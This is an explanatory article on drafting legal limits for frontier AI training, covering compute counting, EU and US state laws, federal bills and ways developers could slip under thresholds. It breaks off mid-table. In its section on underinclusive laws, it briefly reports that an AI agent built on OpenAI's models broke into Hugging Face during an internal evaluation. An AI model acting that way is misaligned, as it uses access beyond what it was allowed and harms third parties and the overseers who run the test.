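# Drafting statutory limits on frontier AI training compute and capabilities

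## What a statutory limit on AI training is, and what the law now says

A statutory limit on AI training is a provision in a law that restricts how far a developer may go in building an AI system. The limit can be an amount of computing power or a capability the finished system must not have. The European Union, California and New York have each set a computing threshold in law. A developer who crosses it takes on duties such as testing or reporting but may continue training. A bill that reached the US Congress in September 2026 would stop the training itself, at least temporarily, but it has not become law.

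### Training and how engineers count it

The AI models these laws target are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A program feeds the model text, the model predicts the next word or word fragment (a token), and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually continue with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

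Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the total for most language models with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with two to compute a guess and four to work out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

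A FLOP count measures the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them, and a drafter who confuses the two will regulate the wrong thing. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on both models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

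The two numbers that recur in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip since 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a real training run. One such chip would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a month. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same month would take a hundred thousand chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $14 million and the larger about $140 million.

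Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability, and it appeals to drafters because developers must plan and pay for it in advance. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase. Models with lower error also turned out to write better code and answer harder questions. But models trained with similar compute can differ in ability. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and over four times the data, and got clearly better results.

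### Ceilings and triggers

A ceiling is a level of training compute or capability that the law forbids anyone to exceed. A trigger is a level above which legal duties begin. In road law, a speed limit is a ceiling, and the weight above which a driver needs a lorry licence is a trigger.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is a clear example of a trigger. Once a system's training passes 10^26 operations, its developer must join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data or weights on request. The developer may not release the system while out of compliance, but the bill does not limit the training run itself.

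The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is harder to classify because its compute threshold changes function over time. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version covers systems at or above 10^25 operations, and that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The threshold is a ceiling during that pause and a trigger for review afterwards. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill would also permanently ban AI that outstrips human cognition or could destroy or disempower humanity, which is a capability limit because it depends on what a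 system can do, regardless of what went into building it.

The same number may be good enough for a reporting duty but too crude for a prohibition. A misplaced reporting trigger mostly creates unnecessary paperwork or leaves a regulator uninformed, while a misplaced ceiling stops lawful research or allows the system the legislature meant to prevent.

### Statutes, rules, orders and treaties

A limit's legal form determines how hard it is to change. Passing or amending an act of Congress ordinarily requires the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. An agency rule rests on a delegation, a grant of power in a statute that lets officials fill in or revise a term, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it alone, as Donald Trump did with Executive Order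 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A treaty binds states, and a government usually needs domestic law to apply its terms to companies.

### Three ways to miss the target

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill risks being overbroad, meaning that it would cover conduct it has no reason to cover. It applies to any AI system above 10^26 operations, which would include a system that only forecasts weather, if one grew that large. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, limits its scope to models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks.

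An underinclusive law misses conduct it was meant to reach, as when a noise rule lists only drums and trumpets and so doesn't cover loudspeakers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, may have such a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties, whereas this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters may not have known about it.

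A brittle law suits its purpose when it is enacted but stops doing so after a foreseeable technical change. For example, a city that taxes large cars by engine size will collect nothing from a three-tonne electric car. A limit on AI training compute could fail in the same way if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

### The instruments in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest training compute threshold now in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Washington policy group Future of Privacy Forum, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.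 Illinois' SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the group wrote, uses the same definition. All three measures require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's measure and within 72 hours under the other two.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act uses dollar thresholds. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the two-dollar price assumed above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and more if prices fall. The bill's word is "developed", which could include failed experiments and evaluations as well as training, though Broadband Breakfast describes the test as the cost of training.

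| Instrument | Date | Number | What the number does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Trigger: evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Trigger: reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
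| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Trigger: published safety plan, transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 operations | Trigger: duties close to California's | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| S. 2938 | September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Trigger: federal testing, with no release without it | Bill; referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
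| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | July 2026 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | Trigger: published safety plan, audits, outside verification | Bill; in House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | July 2026 | No FLOP number; $100 million of computing | Trigger: keep the ability to shut the system down | Bill; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | September 2026 | 10^25 operations in the House bill, adjusted yearly | Ceiling during the pause, then a trigger for federal approval; the permanent ban rests on capabilities | Bills; in committee in both chambers |

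Every enacted number in the table is a trigger, as was the one in the revoked order. Ceilings appear only in proposals, including the Sanders and Casar bill and draft treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published one such treaty in November 2025, a model agreement that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. Sanders has also proposed a ban further up the supply chain in S. 4214 (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI.

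All of the federal bills face obstacles. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Lieu wants his enacted before that date. Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's outline would let more protective state laws stand. The White House is another obstacle. According to The Standard, Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

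### The dispute over exact terms

Supporters of exact numbers argue first that a number gives developers clear notice of what the law forbids. A developer knows the size of a training run months ahead because it has to reserve the chips. If the statute forbids training above 10^26 FLOP, the company's lawyers can tell the engineers before the start whether the run is legal, and an inspector can check the answer later against chip counts and running times. If the same clause included the phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability", a court would have to settle a question on which researchers disagree. Supporters give even more weight to timing, because a ban on building a dangerous system has to take effect before the system exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities but the compute is already on order. A number in the statute also binds the government, since officials under pressure from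 industry cannot quietly reinterpret it.

Critics answer that legislatures want to control what AI systems can do, and that training compute becomes a weaker guide to this as engineers get more ability out of each operation. Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold. One way is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's skill, while most of the compute counts toward the larger model's total. Another way is to let the finished model work longer on each answer, which uses inference compute (the computing power a model consumes when it runs) and adds nothing to the training total. And as chips get cheaper, a threshold that once covered only a few very large companies begins to cover ordinary firms.

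The history of the 10^26 threshold gives the critics some support. No publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the executive order in 2023. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that several have, yet the state laws of 2025 and the FRONTIER Act of 2026 use the same figure. This may be harmless for a reporting duty, or even intended, since the duty was meant to cover the largest models once they arrived. But a ceiling at that level would have begun as a limit on future systems and would now ban the kind of system already on sale.

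The limit also faces a diplomatic objection. Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If Congress fixes the limit at 10^25 and a negotiating partner will accept only a different number or unit, American diplomats must go back to Congress before they can conclude an agreement. Those who favour the number can reply that it gives diplomats a firm opening position, and that other governments have little reason to trust a promise with no law behind it.

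Loose terms also cause problems. A vague line puts the burden on the wrong company, because a cautious developer stays well clear of it while a bold one goes up to it and litigates. If the statute leaves the line to an agency, the agency may set it too late or not at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to provide for changing the value and, if necessary, the metric. Most of the bills in Congress allow for such changes in some form, but they differ widely in how much room they leave. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but never lower it, while under S. 2938 a new definition would take effect only once Congress approved it.

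## Choosing what the statute should limit

Governments and AI companies mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced systems. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the terms they use for these systems are not synonymous. Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Whatever the term, a drafter has to choose what to measure, which might be the training run, the finished model, the machines, the building, the company, or the speed at which one model leads to the next.

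The choice of what to limit affects how easily regulators can enforce the statute. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcing limits on frontier AI is fundamentally different from enforcing limits on earlier technologies with civil and military uses, because compliance is hard to verify. But some things a statute could limit are much easier to check than others. A half-built data centre is visible in satellite photographs, while a company's own use of its model may leave traces only in its logs.

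| Object of the limit | What an inspector measures | Earliest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total operations, from chip counts and running times | Before the run, from the developer's plan |
| Capabilities | Results of tests on the model | During training, on a saved copy; fully only afterwards |
| Computing hardware | Top speed of the machines in one place | When the owner installs them |
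| Data-centre construction | Power supply, rack design and cooling | Before building starts, from the plans |
| Company size or spending | Revenue or research budget | When the year's accounts close |
| Pace | Days between finishing a model and using it to build the next | During the wait, from internal usage records |

### Compute and capabilities

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold spares small developers because the largest training runs cost so much. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could track the few companies involved through their purchases of chips and energy.

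Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against basing a law on the first large training run, because reinforcement learning and inference compute now matter more than they did. They also note that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A compute limit could miss such a system while also covering a much larger, harmless one.

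A perfect capability test would never wrongly flag a developer, but real tests miss abilities that the testers fail to elicit. If a model is tested only after training, the developer already has its weights by the time it fails.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by relative capability, as general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best. This definition suits a discussion of whom to audit, but it would be awkward in a prohibition because a company's legal position would depend on what its rivals had built. They concede that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

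### Machines and buildings

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) measures hardware by its speed. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. It applies to machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 in a number format common in training, so the threshold is about 100,000 chips. The same chip is about twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers. The bill does not specify a format, so an official could also set the threshold at about 50,000 chips.

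Defining covered data centres by speed ignores what they are used for. A centre that only recommends videos would count if it were fast enough, while a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between two slower sites. The definition in S. 5616 also appears broader than the one in Executive Order 14110, which covered only machines joined by the fast networks that large training runs need. S. 5616 mentions those networks after the word "including", which makes them an example rather than a condition and appears to bring in unconnected machines as well. These problems matter little in S. 5616, which only requires owners to report the site's location and their own name, but a ban using the same definition would outlaw a great deal of ordinary computing.

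Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would act earlier, by stopping the construction or upgrading of AI data centres. A site qualifies if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also qualifies if it has a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. An inspector can check this second test from blueprints, but it applies whether or not the site is used for AI. It would cover El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer of about 30 megawatts that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons.

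If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. But the bill would let existing data centres keep running, and companies could still train models in them. It also doesn't define "upgrading", so lawyers would argue over whether replacing worn-out chips with faster ones counts. If such replacements don't count, computing capacity could keep growing at existing sites.

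Some of this breadth may be deliberate, because S. 4214 addresses more than training. Its moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity bills, the environment and other matters, and had expressly lifted it. A drafter who wants only to limit AI training should ask which of those purposes the definition was meant to serve before copying it.

### The pace of development

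In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself, which, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies to models that advance the state of the art.

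How much the wait would slow a company depends on how often new models arrive. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that new models used to arrive every six to nine months but now arrived every three or four, and that automated research might cut the interval to one or two. A wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between half and all of a three- or four-month cycle, but the company's researchers can still use older models to work on the next one.

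The wait may also never begin if a company improves its model slightly every month, because no single version may be "much more capable" than the last. To prevent this, a statute would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, even if the company has released others since.

The limit can also catch too much. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in shared code has arguably helped to build its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one supporter of pacing who admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit. Casar objects to the aim itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he told Amodei Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A wait can only postpone such a system. Amodei would therefore add a power to block models that pass certain capability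 thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute, but according to Diario TI he proposes no values for the thresholds.

### Rules and standards

A drafter can write a limit on any of these objects as a rule or as a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what is lawful before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge or official to decide that in each case, usually afterwards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives an example of a very broad standard for AI, that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

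*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey them and every court that applies them must work out what they require. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs R more to write than a standard but saves S each time someone applies it. If people apply it n times, the rule is cheaper when n × S is greater than R. If the conduct comes in k kinds and each needs its own rule, the legislature pays R for each kind, and rules are cheaper only when n × S is greater than k × R.

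Rules suit frontier training less well than driving, because frontier training is neither frequent nor repetitive. If developers started thirty runs a year above 10^26 FLOP, each with its own methods, data and purpose, a legislature that wrote a rule for each would use most of the rules only once. Judging each run separately looks cheaper. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, a $1 million review would add less than one per cent to the cost of a run.

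But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer who learns in court that a training run was unreasonable has already built the model. An unstated standard is even worse. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria".

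Permits can solve the timing problem, because an official applies the standard before the run starts. Officials could not review millions of drivers this way, but they can review thirty training runs. The law must still identify those thirty, and every company and university that trains a model has to know whether it needs a permit. Because this question comes up often and the answer is nearly always no, a rule settles it more efficiently than a standard. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports using a numerical threshold to decide who needs a permit and a standard to decide who gets one.

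Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A single compute limit is a simple rule, and a schedule with different limits for language, biology and weather models is a more complex one. A drafter who finds the single limit overbroad can add detail to the rule without resorting to a standard such as "reasonable".

### Companies rather than models

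*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. One attraction is that a company remains covered by the law when its methods change, so it cannot escape by distilling a large model into a small one or by spending more on inference compute. The law can also address risks that don't belong to any one model. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for auditing whole organisations, since harm can come from weak security, poor decisions or a model the company never releases. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved an unreleased model.

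However, duties on a whole company are hard to define. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't easily game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy.

A size test also misses new and small developers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan prepared in June before introducing the FRONTIER Act, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If a laboratory opened in January 2027 with $2 billion from investors, it could complete a training run above 10^26 operations that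 summer and sell nothing until 2028. Even if its sales passed $50 million in 2028, the draft's duties would not apply until 1 January 2029, about eighteen months after the run.

The draft counts every affiliate's revenue, presumably so that a wealthy parent cannot avoid the limits by training through a small subsidiary. But its definition of "affiliate" requires control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, may exclude a parent that owns the subsidiary directly.

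Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 narrows the gap for new companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, but the laboratory imagined above would still be exempt if it spread its $2 billion over three years.

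That may be an acceptable trade-off for sparing start-ups from reporting duties, but it makes much less sense for a ceiling. A model that is too dangerous for OpenAI to build is no safer when a company with $40 million in sales builds it.

### Combining the tests

A statute that joins its tests with "and" exempts a developer that falls below any one of them, as the new laboratory does under the revenue test. If the tests are joined with "or", meeting one is enough, so the statute also covers whatever any single test catches by mistake. This is why S. 4214 covers El Capitan, whether or not anyone uses the machine for AI.

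Tests can also run in sequence, with a simple one determining who must take a more demanding one. S. 5616 starts with models above 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. Before release, the developer would have to evaluate whether the model increased the risk of an attack in those fields compared with the risk from a person without such a model. A Commerce Department official would then have up to 90 days to review the results and could prohibit release if the safeguards were insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

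The sequence is sound, but the text has gaps. It covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", which an unreleased model usually is not, so on a literal reading the review before release might never apply. The text also does not expressly forbid release during the review, though regulations might. The first test undermines the second for specialised models, because a biology model reaches the review only at 10^26 operations, a thousand times the figure that Executive Order 14110 used for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead setting one threshold for general capabilities and separate ones for particular risks, any of which would be enough. They also suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which would limit false alarms.

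A limit on training needs an earlier review than S. 5616 provides, because that bill would let a developer keep a prohibited model and use it internally. Before a training run, officials can examine the developer's plan and its previous model. During the run, they can test saved copies of the new model. If the law required a test at 10^25 FLOP and another each time the run's total compute doubled, officials would have four chances to stop the run before it reached 10^26 FLOP.

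## Writing a limit on training compute

A statute could limit training compute in a single sentence: "No person may train an AI model using more than 10^25 operations." But two honest companies could disagree about whether the same model was legal if one counted only the main training run and the other also counted fine-tuning and the operations an older model used to generate training text. The sentence also doesn't specify who does the counting or whether two companies may each do half the training.

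The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the most detailed answers so far and include an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, and it can change them without an amendment to the Act. The American texts deal with the same questions in a sentence or two, or not at all.

### Two estimates of the same run

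The first method is the formula given earlier, C ≈ 6 × N × D. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula overstates the compute used to train a "mixture-of-experts" model if a statute defines N as the total number of parameters, because such a model sends each token through only part of its network. If the model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for each token, a run that takes about 10^25 FLOP would be counted as 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, therefore counts only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require. This made little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which the simple estimate was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and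 a detailed one was 4.06 × 10^25.

The second method calculates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is reduced because they are idle part of the time until data arrives. The European Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 30 days to perform the same 1.02 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, or about 24 days at the 50 per cent that the Commission assumes in its examples.

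Erben and colleagues report that real training runs achieve between 20 and 60 per cent utilisation, the share of the chips' peak throughput that is actually used. So an inspector who knows only that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days cannot tell whether they performed 5 × 10^24 operations or 1.5 × 10^25. The same run would fall under a 10^25 ceiling if the developer reported 35 per cent utilisation, but over it at 45 per cent. The statute should therefore require developers to log utilisation during the run, before they know which figure would keep them under the ceiling.

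The two methods usually give somewhat different totals, and Erben and colleagues found that they differed by an average factor of about 1.4 across 23 models. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and then averaging the two, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. If the estimates are 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, so the choice of mean decides whether the run is legal under a limit of 10^25. An average is good enough for a reporting duty, but for a ceiling it is safer to use the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the gap, because a developer can lower the average by understating one estimate.

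The statute must also specify how the ceiling treats errors in compute estimates. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. If a ceiling applies to the developer's best estimate, some runs will lawfully exceed it. If it applies to the top of the error range, a developer facing a 10^25 ceiling has to keep its estimate to about 7.7 × 10^24 or less. The second approach suits a ban better, and a legislature that finds this too strict can set a higher ceiling.

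### Operations and precision

California's law and both federal bills that use a 10^26 threshold count "integer or floating-point operations", where integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers. The EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on very short numbers. A company that trained such a model could argue that a limit on floating-point operations excludes most of its training computation, an argument the American wording avoids.

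Floating-point numbers come in lengths such as 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. Erben and colleagues point out that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16. If a statute counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 32-bit one, a developer could switch to 16 bits and do nearly twice as much useful training under the same ceiling. The Commission avoids this by counting all operations equally.

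An inspector still needs to know the number format, because the chip's peak speed depends on it. If a chip handles two formats at once and the records don't separate them, Erben and colleagues would assume the shorter one. That can double the compute estimate, which gives the developer a reason to keep better records.

### What counts as training

Post-training is the easiest case. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, counts compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. Without such a clause, a developer could stop its first run just under the limit and continue training under another name.

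In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task can take far more computing than the adjustments to its weights that follow. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it. A clause that counted only the computing used to change the weights would have missed over 99 per cent of the total. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers the attempts, but a ceiling should expressly include them.

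When counting training compute, the European Commission leaves out failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and research that helps only through what people learn from it. Ordinary research therefore doesn't count, but a laboratory could also train a hundred separate models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, almost 10^27 in total, without crossing a ceiling of 10^25. That is acceptable if the legislature wants to prevent any single very capable model, but it does little to slow the research behind the next one. The exclusion should apply only if no weights or data from the failed run end up in the finished model.

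Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the selected text takes 6 × 10^23. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all the text, including the rejected text, unless the data is publicly accessible.

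That exception makes sense for text that strangers post online, since nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote it. But on a literal reading, a developer could publish its own synthetic data and subtract 2 × 10^24 from its total. A statute could prevent this by excluding public data only when someone unconnected with the developer made it. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly because a company that buys such data would otherwise have an advantage over one that makes it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose preamble expressly lists synthetic data generation as part of training.

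Distillation shows how much these choices matter. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, might generate 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate those tokens brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, and including the teacher's own training brings it to more than 2 × 10^26. If the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, the student is well below it, slightly above it or at about 20 times the ceiling, depending on which compute the rule counts.

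The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but appears to count the compute used to generate synthetic data with it, if the data is not public. Counting the teacher's training too would be overbroad, because it would outlaw almost any small model that had learned from a very large one. The small model's developer also often cannot find out how much compute the teacher's training used. The exclusion weakens a ceiling less than it weakens a trigger, because nobody in the country may train a teacher above the ceiling once the law is in force. It still leaves a gap for teachers trained abroad or before the law took effect, which a separate clause on distilling from those models would address more precisely than a counting rule.

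Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, trains each with another 10^24 FLOP and merges them. Counting each operation once gives a total of 10^25 FLOP. Adding the four models' totals together counts the shared base four times and gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights but does not address the overlap, whereas Erben and colleagues would count a shared base once.

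They make an exception for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from finished models, for which they would count only the compute of the largest one. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They reason that combining models adds less ability than the summed compute suggests, but they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. A ceiling should use the sum, even though it will sometimes overstate what the combined model can do.

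### Later changes, by the same company or another

The AI Act's preamble describes the work it counts as done "prior to deployment". A ceiling with that wording would give developers a reason to release a model early and continue training it afterwards. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by counting "any subsequent" fine-tuning, with no end date.

Later training is harder to regulate when a different company does it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small firms paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a limit on total compute. If a model starts at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and three companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the total so far, it ends at 1.1 × 10^25, though none of them reached the one-third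 threshold.

SB 53 has a different gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company used more than 10^26 itself. Under a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer, though a court might count the original run toward the second company's total. S. 2938 handles this better, because it covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold.

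The words "intends to use" are still worth copying, because they make the law apply to a developer as soon as a large run begins. The FRONTIER Act leaves them out. It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company halfway through a run could argue that its model doesn't qualify yet. A ceiling should forbid both starting a run that the developer expects to exceed the limit and continuing any run that reaches it.

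The FRONTIER Act has two more drafting problems. It counts training for any "other substantial modification", but defines that phrase as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, and the definition assumes that the model is already a frontier model, although the count is supposed to determine whether it is one. The bill also cites the threshold as "subsection (l)", but its definitions are numbered and the threshold is in paragraph 12. A court would probably read "(l)" as paragraph 12, because L is the twelfth letter, but a defendant facing prison would have good reason to contest that reading.

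S. 2938 has no counting rule. Its definition of "computing power" includes the resources used to "deploy, and run" models as well as to train them, while its threshold applies to systems "trained using" that power. A regulator could therefore claim that inference compute counts. That would be a major change. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts inference compute. Nothing else in the bill suggests that its sponsors intended the change.

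| Counting choice | EU guidelines | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Counts | Counts | Not stated |
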